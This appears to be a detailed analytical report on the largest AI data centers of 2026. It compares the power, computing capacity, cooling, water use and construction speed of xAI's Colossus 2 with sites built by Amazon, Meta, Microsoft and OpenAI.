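Sandhu (2025), *Meta plans massive AI data centres across the US*, quoted Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, describing Prometheus as a "multi-gigawatt data center" that would start operating in 2026. It did start, but Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* projects only 1,022 megawatts of IT power when Meta finishes the site in 2028. It is hard to tell what is running because the site is a mix of weatherproof tents, rented buildings and ordinary data centers spread along the whole length of a business park. Epoch AI used infrared drone video to check one group of six tents. On 31 August 2026, four of the six (67%) had warm roof vents, which agrees well with the share of turbine capacity in use at the gas plant next door, about 69%.

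Tom's Hardware reported that Microsoft announced Fairwater Wisconsin as the world's most powerful AI data center. Its first building started in April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*, and the site has so far been smaller than the Fairwater site in Georgia. It may still become the most powerful, because its plans for 2028 total 2,263 megawatts, more than for any other site Epoch AI tracks.

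Oracle has given the most precise account of the group. On an earnings call on 10 September 2026, one of its executives said it had delivered six of Abilene's eight buildings, with 618 megawatts of capacity, to OpenAI. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the other two followed around 1 November, which would complete the site at 824 megawatts. OpenAI once planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts. It then moved the additional capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took the neighboring 900-megawatt site, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*.

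### The forecast of November 2025

Two months before Musk's post, Epoch AI forecast the month in 2026 when each of five data centers would pass a gigawatt of facility power. Press accounts of Epoch AI's work later disagreed about which company was first. Komersant's *Musk's company is the first in the world* said Epoch AI had found that xAI was the first to exceed a gigawatt, but Epoch AI's records do not support this. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026) concluded from Epoch AI's timeline that Amazon would get there first.

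Epoch AI's later records make it possible to check the forecast. At its default PUEs, 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for others, Amazon needs 833 megawatts of IT power for a gigawatt of facility power, and xAI needs only 714. New Carlisle reached 910 megawatts on 23 March 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate:

910 MW × 1.2 = 1,092 MW.

In May 2026, Epoch AI's database listed New Carlisle as the largest site it tracked, at 1.1 gigawatts, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI's Updated Data Centers Database*.

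| Data center | Forecast for 1 GW of facility power | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | Passed it by 23 March |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | Passed it between 6 April and 15 June |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026, "borderline" | About 760 MW since June, with no further growth projected |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | About 810 MW at the end of November; now due in July 2027 |
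| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | 990 or 1,150 MW since November, depending on the PUE |

Epoch AI correctly predicted the order of the first two data centers but was too optimistic about the timing of all five. Abilene is ambiguous because it falls between the two defaults. Oracle is usually counted as a hyperscaler, which would leave the site about 10 megawatts short of a gigawatt, but a smaller company, Crusoe, built it. Epoch AI was more accurate on computing capacity. It predicted that Colossus 2 would be the most powerful AI data center of 2026, with 1.4 million H100-equivalents, and by late November its estimate was 1.475 million.

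### How certain the order is

New Carlisle's first place by facility power is uncertain. If its IT power in March was 8.5% lower than Epoch AI's estimate, the site did not reach a gigawatt until its next two buildings, which Epoch AI dates to October. By then Colossus 2 had passed a gigawatt. These estimates can easily be off by a factor of 1.4, so an error of 8.5% would be small.

A lower PUE could also change the result. Below 1.10, New Carlisle's 910 megawatts would come to less than a gigawatt of facility power. A PUE lower than the default is plausible because Amazon cools the site with outside air and has no external cooling plant there, which tends to save electricity.

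The date New Carlisle passed a gigawatt is also uncertain. A satellite image from 9 February showed incomplete generators at the five buildings that took it past that mark. Epoch AI inferred from how long earlier buildings had taken that these were running by 23 March. The rough date for Colossus 2, 10 May, is only seven weeks later. Epoch AI has misjudged Amazon's pace by more than that. In June it expected New Carlisle's next two buildings to be ready that month, but it later added four months because their cooling units were unfinished.

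Amazon's New Carlisle data center is still more likely to have been first, because Epoch AI's central estimates put it ahead. Any one of these errors could reverse the order, but the estimates could also be wrong in the other direction, which would put New Carlisle further ahead. For example, a PUE of 1.3 would give it almost 1.2 gigawatts in March.

The evidence suggests that Colossus 2 reached a gigawatt of IT power first. Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle reached 1,037 megawatts on 19 October, but no image confirms this. The date is based on a rule of thumb that buildings start operating about five months after their roofs are complete, plus the extra four months. Colossus 2 already had about 946 megawatts in June, and that estimate was probably low.

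SpaceX's accounts support the same conclusion. The company's second-quarter total was 1.4 gigawatts. Subtracting Epoch AI's figure of 340 megawatts for Colossus 1 leaves about 1.06 gigawatts, presumably nearly all at Colossus 2. Some of the GPUs may not have been running at the end of June, but xAI had another 16 weeks to switch them on before New Carlisle's estimated date.

A larger site could in principle exist without anyone but its owner having noticed. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, its data covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity by September 2026. An earlier version covered only 26%, but Epoch AI had looked for the largest sites first and thought it had probably not missed many of them, according to *Largest AI Data Center*, its study of the record. A gigawatt site is also very hard to hide from satellites.

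### Computing capacity instead of power

New Carlisle led Epoch AI's power ranking in the autumn of 2026, but Colossus 2 had been ahead in computing capacity since the summer.

The reason is the chips. Amazon's first seven buildings at New Carlisle had 398 megawatts of IT power and the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. The first cluster at Colossus 2 had 239 megawatts and the equivalent of 278,000. Per megawatt, that is

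- New Carlisle: 300,000 ÷ 398 = about 750 H100-equivalents
- Colossus 2: 278,000 ÷ 239 = about 1,160 H100-equivalents.

Each Trainium2 has about 0.6 times the theoretical computing speed of an H100 and needs about 0.8 kilowatts of IT power. A GB200 is 2.5 times as fast as an H100 and needs 2.2 kilowatts. Amazon therefore needs about 54% more power than xAI to reach the same speed.

By the end of November Epoch AI had raised its estimate for Colossus 2, and the site led on both measures.

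| Data center | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 790 |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Prometheus | 676 MW | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 636 MW | 769,000 | 1,210 |

Abilene ranks ahead of New Carlisle in computing capacity, although it has a fifth less power. The four sites with Nvidia chips have similar computing capacity per megawatt.

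The record for power has changed hands several times. In August 2024 Google's data center in Papillion, Nebraska, held it with 237 megawatts. Colossus 1 took it in February 2025 with 278, New Carlisle in June 2025 with 398, and Colossus 2 a year later with 946. Epoch AI calculates that the record has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI's June 2026 study. If both trends are right, the computing capacity per watt at the leading sites doubles every

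1 ÷ (1/7 − 1/10) = 23 months,

so most of the growth in these sites' capacity has come from using more electricity, and the rest from better chips.

The June study also credited Prometheus with the computing record twice, in February and May 2026. In October, Epoch AI revised its figures after concluding that Meta's tents had started much later than it had thought, and under the new figures Prometheus never led. Musk's rivals for the record were Amazon and Microsoft. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* gives that site 388,000 H100-equivalents from mid-October 2025, enough to lead until New Carlisle overtook it in late December. Microsoft's last two buildings in Atlanta may have regained the record in June 2026. Epoch AI dates them to 14 June, one day before the estimate that put Colossus 2 far ahead, but both dates are too rough to show which came first.

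### What counts as one cluster

SpaceX says xAI was the first to deploy a "coherent" gigawatt-scale training cluster. A rival with more megawatts would disprove this only if its chips could work together on one model. Epoch AI's rankings can't settle the matter because they don't take this into account. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they are near each other, usually within 10 kilometers, and share an owner or operator, whether or not a network connects them.

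Before Colossus 2 existed, xAI and Nvidia described Colossus 1 as the largest "single coherent" training cluster on Earth, according to Measured AI. SemiAnalysis made a similar claim about Colossus 1 in 2025 but excluded Google, which it called a "master of multi-datacenter-training." That exclusion matters because Google can train one model across several data centers, using more computing power than its largest single site provides.

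At the start of 2026, SemiAnalysis ranked groups of linked campuses and put Google's groups around Omaha and Columbus, Ohio, in the top two places. New Carlisle came fourth. Data Center Richness reports that SemiAnalysis credited the Columbus group with more than a gigawatt of computing capacity, about half of it for AI and the rest for ordinary cloud services. By Epoch AI's figures, the three Google sites it tracks there, in New Albany, Columbus and Lancaster, had a combined 692 megawatts of IT power when Musk made his announcement, compared with 579 megawatts for Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 together. Google was therefore ahead if each company's sites are added together.

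Measured AI's *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster* reports that Meta and Google were both aiming for a gigawatt of working AI computing in central Ohio by the end of 2026. Their main sites face each other across a road.

Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says a dedicated network joins the company's Fairwater data centers so that sites in different states can train a model together as a "virtual supercomputer." Fairwater Atlanta and Fairwater Wisconsin had a combined 1,005 megawatts of IT power by mid-June 2026. If Microsoft's description is accurate, the two sites also form a gigawatt training cluster, which reached that size at about the same time as Colossus 2.

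Distance makes training harder. The two Fairwater sites are roughly 1,100 kilometers apart, so light takes more than five milliseconds to travel between them through glass fiber. That delay is tolerable when a training step takes seconds, but the amount of data is a bigger obstacle. Sites that train copies of one model have to combine their corrections to the model's parameters, and for a model with a trillion parameters these corrections can take up two terabytes. Sending them in one second would require a link that carries 16 terabits a second. Engineers can reduce the traffic by letting each site train alone for many steps between exchanges, but the copies then diverge and the model may learn less from each step.

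Coherence is therefore a matter of degree. GPUs in one building can exchange data after every step with little overhead, GPUs in neighboring buildings can do nearly as well, and GPUs in different states need special methods. SpaceX can fairly claim an advantage for a single site like Colossus 2, but it would lose much of that advantage if it had to count Colossus 1, across the city, to reach a gigawatt.

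SpaceX has also published no evidence that one training run has used all of Colossus 2. Its registration statement lists the GPUs there as separate clusters. Epoch AI cautions that owners can divide a data center among several users and run many jobs on it at once. Colossus 2 crossed a gigawatt of facility power sometime between April and mid-June, and Anthropic was due to begin using part of it in June. If Anthropic started on time, xAI was the only user of the full gigawatt for less than three months, if at all.

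## The chips, network and cooling inside Colossus 2

Colossus 2 is built from 72-GPU racks that Nvidia sells as the NVL72. A cluster of 110,000 GPUs fills about 1,530 of these racks, and the 440,000 GPUs in SpaceX's plans for mid-2026 would fill about 6,100. To train one model on them, xAI has to synchronize thousands of racks, supply power that rises and falls with every training step, and remove the heat.

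### From the H100 to the 72-GPU rack

A GB200 module joins two of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs to an ordinary processor called Grace. The GB300 has the same layout but uses a newer version of the GPU. According to Lenovo Press, a GB300 rack has 18 trays that each hold four GPUs and two Grace processors, and nine more trays that hold the switches connecting them.

Those switches are the biggest change from Colossus 1. They carry NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs, which joins all 72 GPUs in each new rack, compared with eight in each of Colossus 1's H100 servers. Each GPU can also exchange data twice as fast. Nvidia puts the total bandwidth at 130 terabytes a second per rack and says the 72 chips act as "a single, massive GPU".

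The larger group matters because engineers often split a single multiplication across several GPUs, which then exchange partial results many times within one training step. Only NVLink is fast enough for much of this traffic. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory in total, while a GB200 rack has 13.4 terabytes. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, including the records used to update the parameters, so a one-trillion-parameter model needs about 16 terabytes. That is a little too much for one GB200 rack, but it fits in the 20 terabytes of a GB300 rack, with some room for intermediate results.

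The table compares the three chips. Its server power figures come from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which gives about 130 megawatts for the first 100,000 H100s at Colossus 1. The table follows Epoch AI in interpreting "compute power" as GPU server power.

| | H100 at Colossus 1 | GB200 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs per rack | 64 | 72 | 72 |
| GPUs joined by NVLink | 8 | 72 | 72 |
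| NVLink speed per GPU | 900 GB/s | 1,800 GB/s | 1,800 GB/s |
| Memory per GPU | 80 GB | 186 GB | 278 GB |
| Maximum power per GPU | 700 W | 1,200 W | 1,400 W |
| Server power per GPU | 1.3 kW | 1.9 kW | 2.0 kW |
| Server power per rack | 83 kW | 137 kW | 144 kW |
| Peak 8-bit speed (H100 = 1) | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The GB300 is no faster than the GB200 at 8-bit arithmetic, so Epoch AI counts the first and second clusters as the same number of H100-equivalents. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* explains that the GB300 has better memory and is 50% faster at 4-bit arithmetic. Companies use 4-bit numbers mainly to run finished models.

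Estimates differ on how much faster the new racks train. Nvidia projects that GB200s will train a large model four times as fast as the same number of H100s. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta planned a 150-megawatt site with 83,000 GB200s. Meta projected that each would do the work of 2.4 to 2.5 H100s. Fewer of the larger chips fit within the same power supply, so the gain for the whole site was a factor of 1.9. Meta's estimate is probably the better guide to Colossus 2, because Meta had to use it to decide how many chips to buy.

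Meta also budgeted less power for 72 GPUs than the 137 kilowatts that SpaceX's figures imply. Its own version of the system puts 36 GPUs in each of two linked racks. Meta budgeted 112 kilowatts per pair with the GPUs at full power, assuming that the parts of a rack would rarely all peak at once. With every part at its maximum, the pair would need 144 kilowatts, so SpaceX's number looks more like a rated maximum than typical use.

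### How the racks form one cluster

Outside the rack, data travels over a network of cables and switches. For Colossus 1, xAI chose Spectrum-X, Nvidia's version of Ethernet, the networking standard used in most offices. Glenn K. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, lists one 400-gigabit network card for each GPU. The cards connect to three layers of switches, and data travels up and back down through these layers to get from one GPU to any other.

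SpaceX has said much less about Colossus 2. The registration statement credits the site's speed partly to "efficient networking" without naming the equipment. The obvious guess is a newer version of the Colossus 1 network. According to its *Gearing Up for the Gigawatt Data Center Age*, Nvidia offers Spectrum-X cards of up to 800 gigabits a second, twice the speed of those at Colossus 1.

The heaviest regular traffic comes at the end of each training step, when the groups of GPUs that hold copies of the model pool their corrections. For a trillion-parameter model, the corrections take up about two terabytes. If each copy of the model occupies two racks, or 144 GPUs, every GPU is responsible for

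2 TB ÷ 144 = 13.9 GB of corrections.

In the usual method, the GPUs pass the corrections around twice, once to add them up and once to distribute the totals, so each GPU sends about 27.8 gigabytes. A 400-gigabit card carries 50 gigabytes a second, which gives

27.8 GB ÷ 50 GB/s = 0.56 seconds.

NVLink could carry the same data 18 times as fast, but it only connects GPUs within a rack. Engineers avoid some of the delay by sending the first corrections while the GPUs are still calculating the rest.

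That half-second assumes a perfect network. Standard Ethernet tends to send a whole transfer along one path, so two large transfers can end up on the same cable while others are idle. Spectrum-X spreads the packets over many paths, and the receiving card puts them back in order. Nvidia (2024), which sells Spectrum-X, reported that the network at Colossus 1 achieved 95% of its possible throughput while training Grok, and said standard Ethernet would achieve only 60%. The exchange in the example above would take 0.58 seconds at 95% and 0.93 seconds at 60%.

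Lockwood relays a rumor that xAI did not design the four halls of Colossus 1, with 25,000 GPUs each, to run as a single system. Nvidia, however, describes Colossus 1 as one 100,000-GPU machine. Neither account shows how xAI divides up its jobs in practice. The network also needs a lot of power. Meta allotted 8 to 9% of its site's power supply to the switches between racks.

### Slow and broken parts

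Every GPU must finish its share of a training step before any can begin the next, as *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) explains. If one chip in 110,000 runs 10% slow, the other 109,999 wait for it. Meta found that when a circuit nears its limit, a small power cut to every GPU in the job slows training less than a deep cut to a few, because the slowest GPU sets the pace.

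A part that fails completely usually stops the job. Engineers or automated software remove the faulty machine and reload the last saved copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and the cluster repeats the work done since that save. Meta reported in July 2024 that training Llama 3, its largest language model at the time, was interrupted unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days on up to 16,384 H100s, or about once every three hours, mostly because of hardware problems. Training still ran more than 90% of the time, and during that time the GPUs achieved 38 to 43% of their theoretical peak speed.

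At the failure rate per GPU that Meta saw when training Llama 3, a single job on 110,000 GPUs would stop about every 28 minutes, and one on 440,000 about every seven. If each stop wasted five minutes, the smaller job would lose about 15% of its time and the larger one over 40%. The newer racks may fail more or less often than Meta's servers did, and good software can keep a job running without some of its machines. Still, the risk of such frequent stops is a reason to doubt that xAI would often use all of Colossus 2 for one job, even if the network allowed it.

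Public figures for xAI's own runs are scarcer. Nvidia's 95% figure for Colossus 1 measures network performance, not how busy the GPUs were or how often a job had to restart.

### Why the power demand swings

GPUs use far more power when calculating than when exchanging data. In an ordinary data center this hardly matters, because millions of unrelated jobs rise and fall at different times. During training, however, tens of thousands of GPUs calculate at the same time and then pause together to exchange data. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, traces swings in power demand to this cycle and warns that they grow with the size of the job.

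*EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that an H100's power falls by about 80% within milliseconds when it stops to communicate. A job on 50,000 GPUs might therefore drop from 35 megawatts to 7 and climb back every few seconds. Saving a checkpoint or recovering from a fault causes further drops every few minutes.

At a maximum of 1,200 watts each, the 110,000 GPUs in the first cluster at Colossus 2 need 132 megawatts, close to the 137 that Epoch AI's ratios give. An 80% drop would take away

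132 MW × 0.8 = 106 MW.

The power draw of a single job on all 440,000 GPUs could swing by more than 400 megawatts, faster than power plants can follow. Jensen and colleagues write that even a fast gas turbine might adjust its output by only 10 to 20 megawatts a minute. When demand changes faster than supply, voltage and frequency drift, which can damage generators and other equipment. Rhythmic swings can also cause damage far away. In 2019, a load that rose and fell every four seconds damaged generators hundreds of miles away.

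These are close to worst cases. If engineers overlap communication with calculation well, the GPUs never go fully idle. An operator can also fill the pauses with dummy calculations. When Ardestani and colleagues did this on Meta's GPUs, the training pulses disappeared from the site's power demand. The method slowed training by less than 3%, but it wastes electricity.

Nvidia has built some power smoothing into the hardware. Nvidia says GB200 operators can set a minimum power level and limit how quickly demand rises. The GB300 rack also has capacitors, which store a little energy and release it moments later. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) cites an Nvidia test in which the racks' peak demand on the grid fell by about 30%. Jensen and colleagues point out that the capacitors cover only about 60 milliseconds, too short for a pause of half a second. xAI uses Tesla Megapacks for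 much of the longer smoothing.

The power swings should shrink as more of the site is used for inference, which does not create the same patterns, according to Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026).

### Liquid in the racks, fans outside

The GPUs each give off up to 1,200 watts of heat and are packed too tightly for air to cool them. Coolant flows through metal plates that sit on the chips, and a heat exchanger passes the heat to a separate loop of water that runs through the building. The water has to flow at about 200 liters a minute to remove 137 kilowatts from one rack while warming by 10°C.

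Colossus 1 already used cold plates to remove much of its heat. Lockwood reports that its Supermicro racks also have a radiator in the rear door to catch heat that escapes into the air. Nvidia describes the GB300 rack as fully liquid-cooled.

Colossus 2 has two main kinds of cooling equipment outside. The first to arrive were air-cooled chillers, which work like large refrigerators. A compressor drives refrigerant around a circuit, where it absorbs heat from the water and releases it outdoors with the help of fans. A chiller can make water colder than the surrounding air, but its compressor uses a lot of electricity. Epoch AI counted 121 chillers in September 2025, which together could remove about 200 megawatts of heat. That is 1.65 megawatts each, enough for roughly 760 GPUs.

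In the winter of 2025–26, xAI began adding arrays of dry coolers, which use large fans to blow outdoor air over coils. A dry cooler has no compressor, so it uses much less electricity than a chiller, but it cannot cool the water below the outdoor air temperature. xAI also kept adding chillers. The second dry cooler array beside Building 1, half finished in April 2026, has larger fans than the first. Epoch AI also calls the arrays "air-cooled condensers," a name that normally means the outdoor half of a refrigeration circuit. Satellite images show the fans but not the pipes, so the exact design is uncertain.

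The number of GPUs that can run at full load is roughly

cooling capacity ÷ IT power per GPU.

Epoch AI estimated that the site could cool 850 megawatts in June 2026. At 2.15 kilowatts per GPU, that is enough for 395,000 GPUs, about 10% fewer than the 440,000 Epoch believed were installed. The shortfall is smaller than the uncertainty in the cooling estimate, so the site may be able to cool all of them.

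xAI could close a gap of that size anyway by giving each GPU less power. Meta calculated that cutting its GB200s from 1,200 watts to 1,000 would cost only 5% of their performance. It first set the limit at 960 watts, which reduced the power budget of a whole rack by 12%, and later raised it to 1,020. A similar cut would have helped xAI a little in January 2026. With the 350 megawatts of cooling that Tom's Hardware reported, the site could have run about 180,000 GPUs instead of 160,000, still a third of the 550,000 that xAI was planning.

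### What hot weather does

A dry cooler removes heat roughly in proportion to the temperature difference between the water and the outside air. If water reaches the coils at 50°C, the difference is 45 degrees on a winter day at 5°C but only 15 degrees on a summer afternoon at 35°C, so the same fans remove about a third as much heat. Chillers lose less of their capacity in hot weather, but their compressors need more electricity when the site has the least to spare.

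Meta's experience suggests that planners can underestimate how much power cooling needs. Meta set aside about a tenth of its site's power for cooling, but for short periods in the summer of 2025 cooling needed more. Meta's GB200s sit in halls without piped cooling water, so the size of the overrun would differ in Memphis. If cooling falls short, chips slow down to avoid damage, and in a training run all the other GPUs then have to wait for the hottest one.

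xAI's mix of equipment makes sense for a place with mild winters and hot summers. The dry coolers can do most of the work cheaply for much of the year, with the chillers taking over more of it in the heat. But a satellite count made in winter says little about how many GPUs the site can run in August unless the analyst allows for the weather.

### Water

Many data centers evaporate water in towers for cooling, which uses less electricity than chillers but a lot of water. In 2024, the Memphis utility MLGW expected Colossus 1 to use a million gallons a day, according to Lockwood. Evaporating that much water removes about 105 megawatts of heat, which is consistent with the 150 megawatts of power xAI had requested. Colossus 1 has since more than doubled in size, so the estimate may be too low.

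There appears to be no public figure for Colossus 2's water use. Its chillers and dry coolers release heat straight into the air, and the water inside them circulates in closed loops, so cooling the computers should need little fresh water after the loops are first filled. Cooling all 946 megawatts of IT power by evaporation instead would have taken about nine million gallons of water a day. Some data centers with dry coolers spray water on the coils during heat waves, and it would be hard to tell from satellite images whether xAI does.

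Colossus 1 is at the center of the dispute over water in Memphis. The city draws its drinking water from an aquifer, and xAI promised to build an $80 million plant that would clean municipal wastewater for industrial cooling, breaking ground in October 2025. The plant's planned capacity is 13 million gallons a day, shared between xAI and the TVA, and it would reduce the strain on the aquifer by 9%, according to Claw Times' *xAI Memphis water recycling plant paused CFO Anthony Armstrong departs*, a news digest that draws on the Memphis newspaper The Commercial Appeal.

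In April 2026, Samuel Hardiman of The Daily Memphian revealed in *XAI water recycling plant on indefinite pause* that work on xAI's water recycling plant had stopped. Without the plant, he wrote, xAI and the TVA could go on drawing billions of gallons from the aquifer. According to Hardiman's *Elon Musk gives timeline on water recycling plant*, Musk replied on X that the company first had to finish Colossus 2 and make it "extremely stable." xAI said its plans "have not changed," according to E&E News' *XAI sidelines major water reuse project as IPO looms*, and MLGW declined to explain the delay.

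xAI said the plant would protect "billions of gallons of water each year." The numbers support this only if the TVA is included. At full capacity the plant would supply 4.7 billion gallons a year, but a million gallons a day for Colossus 1 comes to 365 million, about 8% of that. Even if Colossus 1 now uses two or three times as much, most of the benefit would have to come from the TVA, which runs a large gas-fired power plant across the street.

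On 1 June 2026, SpaceX told investors that its data centers "include advanced water cleaning, reclamation, and recycling processes." At the time, the largest recycling project connected with them was unfinished and construction had halted. SpaceX may have meant smaller systems inside the buildings.

Memphis's mayor, Paul Young, said xAI had committed to resuming construction of the wastewater recycling plant by the first quarter of 2027, according to Wastewater Digest's *xAI commits to restarting Memphis wastewater recycling project in 2027*. On 20 November 2026, The Daily Memphian's *After delays, officials confirm construction of SpaceXSI’s wastewater-treatment plant will resume* narrowed the date to January. Until the plant opens, Colossus 1 will keep using drinking water for cooling.

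## How the clusters were built so quickly

In its registration statement, SpaceX reports construction times of 122 days for the first 100,000 GPUs at Colossus 1, 91 days for the first cluster at Colossus 2, and 64 days for the second. It compares these with an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100-megawatt data center on undeveloped land. All three clusters were larger than 100 megawatts, yet by these figures xAI built them between six and eleven times as fast as the benchmark.

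The comparison makes xAI look faster than it was, because the company started with existing buildings and, at Colossus 2, the count of days began months after the work did. Even counting from the first land clearing, xAI had the first Colossus 2 cluster running in about a third of the benchmark time.

### What each count of days measures

Musk announced the first cluster on 2 September 2024, in a post that Fortune reproduced, and wrote that his team had built it in 122 days "from start to finish." That puts the start around 2 May, a month before the Greater Memphis Chamber made the project public. The building shell, an old Electrolux factory of 785,000 square feet according to Teslarati, already existed. xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* says that others had told the company to expect the work to take 24 months, and that xAI then doubled the cluster to 200,000 GPUs in 92 days.

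NVIDIA said in October 2024 that the facility and the computer took 122 days to build, and that training began 19 days after the first rack rolled onto the floor. People often quote the shorter figure. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, praised the 19 days in a podcast interview, and HotHardware's *Configuring 100K NVIDIA H200 GPUs Usually Takes Years* presented them as the time it took to set up the whole cluster.

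xAI is unlikely to have installed all 100,000 of Colossus 1's H100s in 19 days. At 64 GPUs per rack, they fill about 1,560 racks, so xAI would have had to install 82 a day. For the cluster it built fastest at Colossus 2, it averaged about 24 a day. Training can start on part of a cluster, and xAI probably started on the first racks while it was still installing the rest. This would also explain why some reports date Colossus 1 to July 2024 and others to September.

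SpaceX doesn't say when the 91 days at Colossus 2 began. They can't have begun with the purchase of the warehouse on 7 March 2025, because they would then have ended on 6 June, and on 17 June Musk told an interviewer that xAI still planned to bring the 110,000 chips online "soon," according to The Daily Memphian's *Elon Musk talks xAI in Memphis and beyond*. If the cluster started around 19 October, the date of the satellite image that Epoch AI relies on, the 91 days began around 20 July, when work at the site had been going on for almost five months. They therefore probably cover the installation of the computers and leave out much of the work on the building, cooling and power.

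The 64-day figure for the second cluster leaves out even more. SpaceX writes that it brought this cluster online "following the initial cluster," which suggests the count started once the first one was running. By then, xAI had the building, a working power plant and part of the cooling.

| Length | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| 19 days | First rack arrives at Colossus 1 | Training begins |
| 122 days | About 2 May 2024, counting back | First 100,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 online |
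| 92 days | First 100,000 GPUs online | Colossus 1 doubled to 200,000 |
| 91 days | About 20 July 2025, counting back | First Colossus 2 cluster online |
| 64 days | Probably when the first Colossus 2 cluster came online | Second cluster online |
| 233 days | Land clearing at Colossus 2, 28 February 2025 | First cluster, by Epoch AI's date |
| 472 days | Land clearing at Colossus 2, 28 February 2025 | About 946 MW of IT power, 15 June 2026 |

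The last two rows are the best measure of how quickly xAI can create a data center. The durations in those rows could be a few weeks too long, because they end on the dates of satellite photographs. Neither Musk nor SpaceX has said how many GPUs had to be working for a cluster to count as "online."

### How other builders compare

Epoch AI times every large site from the first visible construction to first operation, and then to a gigawatt of facility power. Colossus 2 took just under eight months to start operating. If it passed a gigawatt around 10 May 2026, it did so a little over 14 months after the first visible construction.

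In September 2025, the consultancy SemiAnalysis estimated that xAI had done in six months what took Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI 15 months (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025). Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reported that 200 megawatts were already "up and running," but SemiAnalysis had counted cooling equipment, and xAI had not finished connecting the turbines. With Epoch AI's October date, xAI's time becomes nearly eight months, still about half of its rivals'.

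Builders can also be compared by how much capacity they add after a site opens. Epoch AI estimates that between mid-January and mid-June 2026, xAI added 707 megawatts of IT power at Colossus 2, Amazon added 284 at New Carlisle, and Microsoft added 684 across its Fairwater sites in Georgia and Wisconsin. If xAI's second cluster was already running in January, xAI added only about 456 megawatts in that period, less than Microsoft. xAI's lead is therefore clearest when comparing single sites.

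The satellite monitoring company SynMax reviewed 138 data center projects due to open in 2025. Meta had the fastest project, but its average across 11 projects was slower than the industry average. SynMax concluded that the construction method matters more than which company is building. Its data can't rule out that xAI's managers made a difference, but xAI's methods explain much of the time it saved.

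### Where the time went

A cautious developer might secure the electricity, put up a building, install the cooling and only then bring in the computers. Doing these steps at the same time shortens the project from the sum of their durations to roughly the duration of the slowest one.

According to the podcast-summary site Podex, Musk said in a June 2025 talk that xAI wanted 100,000 H100s working together within six months, but suppliers said it would take 18 to 24 months. He split the problem into building, power, cooling and networking, and looked for a quick solution to each. In February 2026, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the episode *Elon Musk*, "I just repeatedly tackle the limiting factor."

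The buildings were the easiest part because xAI used existing ones. It fitted its empty factory and its warehouse with standard racks and liquid cooling, a method Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories* calls a factory model. SemiAnalysis estimates that xAI takes four or five months to construct new halls at Colossus 2, so using an existing building saves up to that much time. But the company has to accept the building's location, including its neighbors and the power lines that already reach it.

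Power was harder to arrange, as Musk told Patel that a utility needs a year just to study a large new connection. xAI instead built its own power plant from many gas turbines, which it put in Mississippi after running into permit problems in Tennessee. The plant still seems to have delayed the first cluster. The Whitehaven warehouse already had a roof when xAI bought it, so Epoch AI's rule of 150 days from a finished roof to first operation would put the opening in early August 2025. Musk's July forecast of "a few weeks" is consistent with this, but in early September xAI had still not fully connected the turbines. Some chips may have run on grid power in the meantime.

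Private power also requires paying for spare capacity. Musk said xAI adds 20 to 25% so that it can take generators offline for servicing. The method will be difficult to repeat at a much larger scale because, by his account, manufacturers have sold all their turbines through 2030. Only three companies cast the turbine blades and vanes.

xAI also lined up its chips before it could use them. Musk was already counting on the 110,000 GB200s in June 2025, about four months before Epoch AI considers them to have been running. Early orders gave xAI some of the first GB200s and GB300s that Nvidia delivered in large numbers. But chips lose value while they wait for electricity. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the first cluster at $9.1 billion. Over an assumed life of five years, each idle month would waste about $150 million. Early customers also have to deal with the faults of a new product. Musk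 told Patel that some new GPUs fail soon after installation, and that they become quite reliable once engineers have weeded those out.

Renting equipment helped xAI work on every part of the project at once. Musk said Colossus 1 had used a quarter of the country's mobile cooling capacity, along with rented generators. xAI could then install permanent equipment while the computers ran. It similarly added dry coolers at Colossus 2 while the first cluster ran. Working this way can leave all the other parts idle if one is late, as probably happened with the turbines.

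The clusters at Colossus 2 come in blocks of about 110,000 GPUs, and the next expansion was the size of two blocks. Building in blocks lets crews repeat work they already know, and each block can start running before the next is ready. According to SpaceX, the second block took 30% less time than the first. Crews would also repeat any design mistake, although there is no public evidence that this has happened.

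### What the speed cost

Building fast doesn't appear to have made the data centers expensive. An early draft of SpaceX's IPO filing put construction of the first two Colossus 2 clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry benchmark, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*. SpaceX removed the figure before publication and kept only the statement that its costs were "considerably lower" than benchmarks. A low figure is plausible for a reused warehouse, but it would be less impressive if it excluded the power plant.

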